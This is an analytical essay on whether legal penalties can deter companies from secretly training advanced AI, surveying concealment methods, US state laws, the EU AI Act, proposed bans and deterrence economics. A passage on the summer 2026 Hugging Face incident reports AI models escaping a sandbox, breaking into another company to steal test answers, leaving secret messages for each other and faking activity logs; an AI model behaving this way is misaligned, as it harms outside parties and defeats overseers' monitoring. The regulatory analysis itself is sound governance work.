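# Can Corporate Criminal and Regulatory Penalties Deter Covert Development of Advanced AI?

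## What a covert training run is and how companies can be punished

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. A covert training run is one that a company hides from an authority that forbids it or has a right to know about it. Duties to disclose already exist. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes a set amount of computation (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Outright bans are still mostly proposals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) works from a draft international agreement that would halt the most advanced development until it can proceed safely.

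Rules like these do little if companies can secretly ignore them. The state ordinarily enforces rules by punishing violations. It can fine the company, withdraw its permission to operate, or send the people responsible to prison. Punishment does not undo a training run, so it is useful mostly as a deterrent. A company that expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the law has a reason to obey it.

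### What goes into a training run

Training a large model takes chips, electricity, data, code, skilled staff and time. It usually has two stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this later stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

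Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to Our World in Data, the highest public estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the same database have no figure, including many of the newest leading models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, roughly estimate the chip time a run needs by dividing its FLOP by the chip's peak speed and by the fraction of that peak which training achieves in practice. For a chip as fast as Nvidia's H100, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a fraction between 15 and 35 percent. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that recurs in American rule-making, needs between 80 and 190 million chip-hours, or 33,000 to 78,000 chips working for a hundred days.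 At their assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $120 million and $560 million.

The ingredients leave different traces. According to Scher, chips and the data centres that house them are the only input with a notable physical footprint. The largest sites draw as much power as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks their construction through satellite images and permits. Data and code are files that a company can copy without anyone outside noticing, but they do leave traces inside the company. Scher points out that researchers often create a paper trail because they benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. Staff can also tell others what they worked on. An investigator would probably use the building, the power bill and the chip purchases to find a run, and the logs, messages and witnesses to prove who ordered it.

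A longer run also gives the authorities more time to notice it. The largest runs usually take three to four months, according to outside estimates cited in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, finds that training times for leading language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. A company could try to stay inconspicuous by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the run of 10^26 FLOP above would take eleven months at best and more than two years at worst. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because algorithms and chips improve so fast that a developer does better to start later. A company whose alternative is not training at all might still accept a slow run.

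### Why a violation need not look like one huge run

A compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a legal duty or ban applies, makes sense if a model's capability depends on the size of its training run. Caputo warned in early 2025 that this assumption was weakening, and OpenAI's data support the warning. Its models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their capability scores were nevertheless 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to what happened after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less computation than that of its predecessor,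 GPT-4.5, although the experiments behind GPT-5 probably pushed the total higher.

Pretraining has since become an important source of progress again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Inspectors would have missed most of the earlier progress if they had watched only for giant pretraining runs, and would now miss a good part of the current progress if they watched only reinforcement learning.

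The most awkward fact for compute thresholds is that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter there rightly notes that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

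Better algorithms also keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls about threefold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold. At the central rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in a little over two years. Finding such improvements can take very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which around half needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so developers still need a larger cluster to confirm them.

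Distillation is another shortcut, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one and so obtains some of the capability that a competitor paid to create. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way. Under a law that considers only the size of the resulting training run, such a project would appear modest.

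### Three ways to offend

A company can hide a run inside a data centre that the authorities already know about, because they do not know what the chips are doing. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. The run of 10^26 FLOP described above would have occupied between two and five percent of that for a hundred days. It would not necessarily stand out, because a large developer always has a lot of work in progress that is not tied to a released model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models made up only about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of money, and research tends to use chips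 less efficiently than a final run does, so the shares of actual computation may differ.

Alternatively, the company can use chips that it never declared. It might rent them through an affiliate, buy them through a reseller, or put them in a building that isn't on any register. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity probably lies outside frontier work, so there are plenty of chips to draw on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) considers hidden rooms inside otherwise legitimate data centres, as well as training spread over many small clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that small sites suit an offender because they employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. The difficulty for the state lies mostly in finding the site. Once it does, the company will struggle to give an innocent explanation for keeping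 a secret cluster.

A company can also train in the open and lie about the run. It may understate the run's size or misdescribe its purpose, as in Baker and colleagues' example of an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computation on weather simulations. Lies about size are harder to prove than lies about purpose. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in how to count computation create loopholes and invite gaming. If the rule does not specify whether the total includes an abandoned first attempt, or reinforcement learning added six months later, a false report may be hard to tell from an aggressive but honest reading of the rule. The state has already found the run, but it still has to show that the company knew its report was false.

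A real case could involve both secret and monitored clusters. Scher expects violators with small secret clusters to want to do their research there and then use larger, monitored clusters for training, which needs much more computation.

### Why a company would hide a run

Most secrecy in the industry is lawful and has an ordinary commercial motive. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers." That is no reason to suspect wrongdoing, but a company that already guards its research so closely would have to change little to hide a project from a regulator. Unusual secrecy is also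 poor evidence of guilt in an industry where every company is secretive.

The desire to stay ahead gives a company a motive to break laws that slow it down. If a company must wait for approval while its rivals continue, or while it fears that they are cheating, it can lose its lead. The pace that Cotra and Denain describe makes each month of delay more damaging. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about a period in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities grow extremely fast, adds other motives for secrecy. A company might hide its progress because it fears that its government would slow it down, shut it down or nationalise it, or because it doesn't want competitors to redouble their efforts.

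A company can benefit from a hidden model without releasing it, by using it to do research. The essay noted that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but at least one company now does. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes charts showing three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of the company's best released model. Anthropic published the charts itself, so this is not an example of a covert run, but it does mean that an authority cannot wait for a product launch to learn what a company has trained.

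The essay gives several good reasons to think concealment would be difficult: investors want to see users and revenue, big data centres are visible, and hundreds of employees are unlikely to keep a secret. It concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning." The argument about employees looks the least likely to hold up over time, because a company could replace many of its researchers with AI workers, whose every action it can monitor and whose memories it can erase, and leave only a small human team that knows about the project.

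### Criminal, civil and administrative sanctions

Legal systems punish companies in three main ways, which differ in who acts and how much they must prove.

Criminal sanctions follow a conviction. A public prosecutor, such as the US Department of Justice, brings the charge and must prove it in court beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious crimes, this includes proving mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent. The court can fine a company or put it under supervision, but only people can go to prison. Scher thinks penalties for banned AI research could plausibly include prison, and guesses that prohibition would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

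Civil sanctions result from a lawsuit by an attorney general, a regulator or an injured party. In most cases, the party suing needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not. The court can order the company to pay a penalty or damages. It can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, and a manager who defies one risks jail for contempt of court.

The regulator itself imposes administrative sanctions under statutory powers, and the company can usually challenge them in court afterwards. They include fines, orders to stop an activity, and the suspension or loss of a licence. Administrative sanctions can be more severe than criminal ones. The European Commission's fines on companies are administrative even when they run to billions of euros, and losing a licence to train may hurt a developer more than a criminal fine would. A single hidden run could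 also lead to administrative, civil and criminal action together if the regulator suspends the licence, the attorney general sues over a false report, and the prosecutor charges the executive who signed it.

Whichever route the state takes, a company deciding whether to cheat has reason to consider the expected penalty, which is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For the expected penalty to be large, the law must state clearly which runs it forbids or requires companies to declare, and the punishment must outweigh the gain. Some company or person must meet the law's tests for guilt. The state must detect the run and then prove it in court. It must also act before the run is over and the model is in use, which may leave it only a few months. Failures at these steps compound. If the state detects half of all hidden runs and proves its case in half of those,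 three in four offenders go unpunished, and a $1 billion fine has an expected cost of only $250 million.

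## What current laws and bills punish, and how severely

Laws enacted in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in the EU, notify the authorities about the largest models. None of these laws forbids training a powerful model, so a company that trains one in secret may break only a reporting rule, by hiding it. Proposals made in Washington and Sacramento since September 2026 would restrict the training itself.

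### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers. The statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to reach that size. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by excluding later training.

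A company can thus become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, but the law does not require it to tell the state that the run has started. Several duties also concern "frontier models", which the law defines as models trained using more than 10^26 operations, and a defence lawyer could argue that an unfinished model does not yet qualify.

A developer must produce its most detailed disclosure, a transparency report, only when it deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outside evaluators access does not count as deployment, so a company that uses a hidden model only for its own work never has to produce the report.

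Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have further duties that cover internal use. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. About every three months, these developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

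A covert run would probably break one of these rules, but which one depends on what the company has promised. If its framework commits it to test every frontier model before using it extensively, skipping the test on the hidden model violates the law. A vaguer framework would give the attorney general less basis for a case. The quarterly summaries have a similar weakness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that developers have to summarise only the assessments they choose to conduct, so a developer can tell the state less by investigating less. The clearest violation would be an outright lie, such as a public statement that the company has assessed all its models when it has not.

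Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The statute does not explain how to count violations. If a company left a hidden model out of four quarterly summaries, the state could perhaps claim $4 million, but it could claim nothing for the training run itself. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with ample funding but little revenue could afford a run above the threshold and face no civil penalty under SB 53 for lying about the risks. A big company could not avoid the penalties by training through a small subsidiary, because the law counts the revenue of all affiliates together.

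An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". This was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. The compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also becoming a problem. LawAI's researchers think that better algorithms will very probably soon produce models that outperform today's best with less compute than that. A company could then secretly train such a model without ever becoming a frontier developer. AB 1, which California legislators introduced in December 2026 mainly to add outside evaluators and stronger enforcement, would lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

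### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these elements prohibits training.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The higher maximum will seldom matter for covert training, because the state must first catch the company in an earlier violation. New York also requires faster incident reporting. It allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, while California usually allows 15 days.

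### The incident that nobody had to report

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed that an AI company's models can break into another company's systems without triggering these laws. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models had carried it out.

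The three state laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, from a single bodily injury up to mass casualties. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

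Arnold and Llerena thought that OpenAI's models had arguably deceived their developer, and that the evaluation had not been designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet, because the break-in caused limited financial loss and no physical injury. They concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

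In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. By late August, METR had found that they left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. California's officials had already taken a position at a hearing on 10 August, where a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

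A covert training run would be even less likely to trigger a report. The break-in had an outside victim, who noticed it, but a hidden run that goes smoothly doesn't injure or attack anyone, so there is no incident to report. The state also has little idea whether companies are meeting even the duties that clearly apply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

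### The EU's duty to notify

The EU comes closest to requiring companies to declare a training run. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will.

The second trigger can apply before training begins. The European Commission reasons in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that companies allocate chips to a large run in advance and so know roughly how big it will be. It expects them to estimate the run's total compute before pretraining begins, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the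 company calculated it. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use in case the total rises. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it alone enforces this part of the Act.

*Article 101* of the Act allows a provider that fails to notify to be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

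The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so it does not have to prove a deliberate plan to deceive. It can impose the same fine on a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, or that refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model. A provider that hides a run and then lies when the Commission formally asks about it gives the Commission a second ground for a fine. Before deciding, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

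The Act, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, reserves fines of up to 7 percent for the practices that Article 5 prohibits outright. These include certain forms of social scoring but not training a large model in secret. Some secondary sources mistakenly apply the 7 percent maximum to general-purpose AI models. INNOQ's *Penalties for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, lists fines of up to 7 percent for withholding information.

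### Models that never reach the market

Whether the EU's duty to notify applies to a covert run depends largely on what the company does with the model. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission says in *Scope and objectives* that research and development before release "are not subject to this regulation."

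This seems to contradict the duty to notify before training has finished. The usual way to reconcile the two is to consider where the company intends to release the model. LawAI's researchers cite a view among legal scholars that the Act's duties apply from the start of work on any model intended for release in the EU, although the authorities cannot enforce them until the launch. On that reading, a company that secretly trains its next commercial model breaks the law during training but faces no consequences until release. It does not matter whether the company trains in Texas or Germany, since the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market.

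The Act can apply even to a model that a company keeps in-house. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used a secret model to make loan decisions would have trouble arguing that the model was for research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also sees a case for applying the Act once a company deploys an AI system internally or uses its outputs in the EU. But it reads the Act as excluding pretraining and post-training before any deployment.

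A company that trains a model in secret and uses it only for AI research would probably escape penalties, which is troubling because getting ahead in research is one of the main reasons to hide a training run. The Commission could argue that research feeding into a commercial product is essential to that product, but this would stretch the wording, and no court has endorsed it. Its argument would be stronger if the company made its public model by distilling the hidden one, because the guidelines interpret "model" broadly and mention distillation as a reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

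The Hugging Face break-in raised the same problem, although OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office. The unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in was "not intended for public release", and LawAI's researchers think it could not have triggered the EU's reporting duty on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, is a more natural basis for the report. If only unreleased models had taken part, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the break-in to the EU.

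If a company that escapes this way later places the model on the market, its obligations count from the moment the model met the conditions for systemic risk, and the Commission can fine it for having failed to notify. The Act therefore gives a company that has trained a model in secret some reason never to release it in Europe.

### Proposals that would forbid the run itself

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a federal proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would remove the need to find a broken reporting rule by permanently banning anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The sponsors announced it on 3 September 2026 with a short summary, before releasing the full text.

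The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do. One test is whether the system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A capability test would cover a small but very capable model that a compute threshold could miss. But capability is harder for a prosecutor to prove than a number of operations, and a developer may not know in advance whether a training run will produce a forbidden system. The pause may therefore be the more useful provision against covert runs, provided the full text specifies which development counts as advanced.

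The penalties would apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause, so a company could be guilty even if its run failed. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. The summary does not explain how this would work, which matters because American companies are generally created under the law of a state, such as Delaware, rather than federal law.

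The maximum sentence in Sanders and Casar's bill, 20 years, would be shorter than the minimum for unlawfully developing or making an atomic weapon. The Atomic Energy Act punishes that crime with 25 years to life, along with a fine of up to $2 million. The sponsors describe 20 years as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They are partly right, because section 832 of the federal criminal code also sets a maximum of 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

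Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill's support in Congress as unclear. Even if the bill fails, it is a useful comparison because it would make the hidden run itself a crime. A prosecutor would not need to prove a false report or a missed deadline, and a company could not defend itself by saying that nobody had asked about the run.

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, goes further than disclosure but stops short of a ban. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent verifiers would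 check the reports. The bill would also cap the compute developers may use to build more capable systems and give the Office of Emergency Services a role in setting the pace.

*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the bill, adds that the caps on research would be proportional and that developers would have to spend a minimum on safety and security and wait before using a new model for AI research. The waiting period would cover a hidden use that present laws largely don't, in which a company uses an unreleased model to develop its successor. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects good objections to its main provisions, and reports that one OpenAI employee who likes other parts of it worries about fractional compute caps.

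A covert run could violate SB 27 by pushing the company over its cap, and it would almost certainly make the monthly report false, which would also be a violation. The verifiers would be best placed to catch a run on chips that the company had declared and then misdescribed. A secret cluster would be harder for them to find because it would not appear in the accounts they were checking.

Mowshowitz mentions another California bill, SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) describes proposed criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human oversight. A company that secretly trained a model and kept it contained would not obviously commit this offence.

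Anthropic has proposed civil penalties based on a developer's revenue, which would bring American law closer to the EU's, where the maximum fine grows with the company. For a developer with $20 billion of revenue, a 1 percent penalty would be $200 million, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation regardless of the developer's size. A revenue-based fine has less effect on a start-up that has raised billions and sold almost nothing, unless the law adds a fixed minimum, as the EU does with its €15 million alternative.

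Congress could also weaken the state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 with federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, warns that the FRONTIER Act as drafted could still displace the state laws even if a court struck down its transparency duties. American developers might then have no specific duty to disclose these risks to anyone.

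The table compares the main penalties. A company could break several of these laws with the same run.

| Law or proposal | What a covert run would break | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | The company's own safety framework, the duty to send risk summaries, or the rule against misleading statements | State attorney general | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
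| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | Similar disclosure duties | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act (enacted) | The duty to notify models above 10^25 FLOP, if the model counts as placed on the EU market | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | The ban on superintelligence or the pause on advanced development | A new federal agency, with prosecutors for criminal cases | Dissolution for companies, 20 years in prison for individuals |

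## How large a penalty must be to outweigh the gain

Whether a maximum fine of $1 million or $600 million deters a company depends on what it would gain by breaking the law and how likely the state is to catch and punish it. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to compare these in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted as Becker (1974). In his model, a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. Offenders may have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts.

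### Becker's model

Suppose a company would gain g from a covert training run, and the state would impose a penalty F with probability p. The company keeps g whether or not it is punished, so its average result is g − pF. A company that cares only about this average will break the law whenever g is larger than pF, so F must be larger than g ÷ p to deter it. If the state punishes one offender in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain.

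The gain is the difference between what a company gets by breaking the law and what it would get from its best lawful option. A developer that could legally train the same model after a six-month review gains only the value of having it six months sooner, minus what it spends on concealment.

The probability p combines the chances that the state detects the run, brings a case and wins it, and a law can make any of these chances low. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that California's law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

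Deterrence also depends on a company's attitude to risk. If a company is indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of punishment (p) deters it exactly as much as doubling the penalty (F). In Becker's model, an offender who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of punishment, and one who dislikes risk responds more to a harsher penalty. It is unclear which attitude the leaders of AI companies have. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee 1981), a law review article on punishing corporations, cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople took bigger risks when deciding in small groups than when deciding alone. One possible explanation is that groups are more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. If so, a few executives discussing a secret project might underestimate their chance of getting caught, and the law would deter them less because deterrence depends on their own estimate of that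 chance.

### A worked example

Suppose a covert run would bring a developer $5 billion. The state has a 50 percent chance of detecting it, a 50 percent chance of bringing charges if it does, and a 60 percent chance of winning if it brings charges. All these figures are hypothetical. The chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.15, so the penalty must exceed about $33 billion ($5 billion ÷ 0.15) to outweigh the gain.

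Delay raises the required penalty further. If the company discounts future money at 15 percent a year, a fine paid in three years costs it about 66 percent as much as one paid today. The penalty would then have to exceed about $51 billion. A court could offset this by adding interest.

The table shows how the required penalty changes with the chance of punishment, keeping the gain at $5 billion.

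| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed if immediate | Penalty needed if three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $100 billion | $152 billion |
| 15 percent | $33 billion | $51 billion |
| 50 percent | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| 90 percent | $5.6 billion | $8.4 billion |

In this example, California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation has an expected cost of $150,000, even without any delay. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion, with an expected cost of $180 million. Better detection alone could not make either fine outweigh the gain, because a company certain to pay the $1.2 billion immediately would still come out $3.8 billion ahead.

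Fines look much more adequate when compliance is cheap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data protection law, using illustrative figures of 100 million rupees a year for compliance, a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. With these figures, a 3 percent chance of punishment makes compliance the cheaper choice, so the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. Fines could also enforce a rule that only requires a developer to declare its training runs, if declaring them costs little. A ban on a run worth billions is much harder to enforce with fines.

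The Indian example also includes reputational loss in the penalty, which is reasonable. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, notes that reputational damage often exceeds the fine, and that a company's share price tends to fall when the scandal breaks, well before sentencing. But in the earlier article, Coffee found little sign that consumers avoided Gulf's petrol or United Brands' bananas after the companies disclosed illegal payments. Customers react more strongly to a dangerous product than to a regulatory offence with no obvious victim, and news that a developer had secretly trained an excellent model might even attract some of them.

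### When the company cannot pay

A company cannot pay a fine larger than its wealth. Coffee calls the resulting problem the "deterrence trap". In one of his examples, a company with $10 million of wealth could gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 percent chance of getting caught. To offset the expected gain, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. Once a fine exceeds what the company can pay, increasing it adds no further deterrence.

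If the chance of punishment is p, a cash fine cannot deter a company with wealth W from a gain larger than p × W. With a 15 percent chance of punishment, fines cannot deter a developer worth $200 billion once the gain exceeds $30 billion, or about $35 billion if the state can also seize the gain. The practical limit is lower because much of a growing company's value comes from expected future profits, which it cannot use to pay a fine, and banks may be reluctant to lend to a company that a court has just convicted.

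Crimes that are easy to conceal are most likely to fall into the trap, because a low chance of punishment raises the fine needed to outweigh the gain. Price-fixing conspiracies often come to light because they involve many companies and employees, but a company can carry out a covert training run alone, although its chip and electricity suppliers may notice.

Even a large bank may be unable to pay a fine big enough to outweigh its gain. Standard Chartered allegedly gained $7 billion by hiding transactions with Iranian clients from the American authorities, and paid $674 million in penalties. Coffee calculates that if the chance of getting caught was 25 percent, the fine would have had to be $28 billion to cancel the gain, and thinks this would almost certainly have bankrupted the bank.

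Economists had analysed a similar limit in accident law. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) considers people and companies that are "judgment proof", or unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on safety, because it stands to lose only the $100 million.

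Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, so extra care only reduces the chance of having to pay. This favours penalties for failing to declare a run over liability for damage the model eventually does. A developer of modest means can avoid the penalty entirely by declaring the run, so even a limited fine gives it a clear reason to declare.

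The usual remedies for judgment-proof companies are minimum asset requirements and compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers insurance for frontier AI. A company with too few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because it would be insuring losses it would never bear. If the law requires insurance, the company pays for possible disasters in advance, through premiums based on its risk. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful when the insurer cannot observe what the company does. This is a serious weakness here, because an insurer cannot charge for a training run it doesn't know about. Minimum asset requirements would at least leave the state something to seize, but they would also exclude small companies that intended to obey the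 law.

### Gains that no fine can match

Some developers may expect a gain far larger than $5 billion. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill and thinks superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong." A company that saw a 1 percent chance of earning $1 trillion from a secret run would value that chance at $10 billion. With a 15 percent chance of punishment, the fine would have to exceed about $67 billion. If the company thought success was likely, no company could pay the fine the formula requires. Its executives might also expect the model to give them so much money and influence that no court could make them pay.

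The possibility of an extremely bad outcome, by contrast, can reduce the penalty needed. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in the same report, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. An executive who agreed would normally have a strong reason not to train the model, whatever the fine.

That reason disappears if the executive believes that a rival will build the system anyway. The danger then seems to exist whether or not the company obeys the law, and obeying also means losing the race. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion and expects to lose half of that if a rival gets there first. Preventing this loss is worth $50 billion, and the required penalty rises to $333 billion. Credible enforcement against every developer would reduce the fear of losing to a rival that cheats, but some temptation would remain because a secret lead is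 worth more when everyone else obeys the law.

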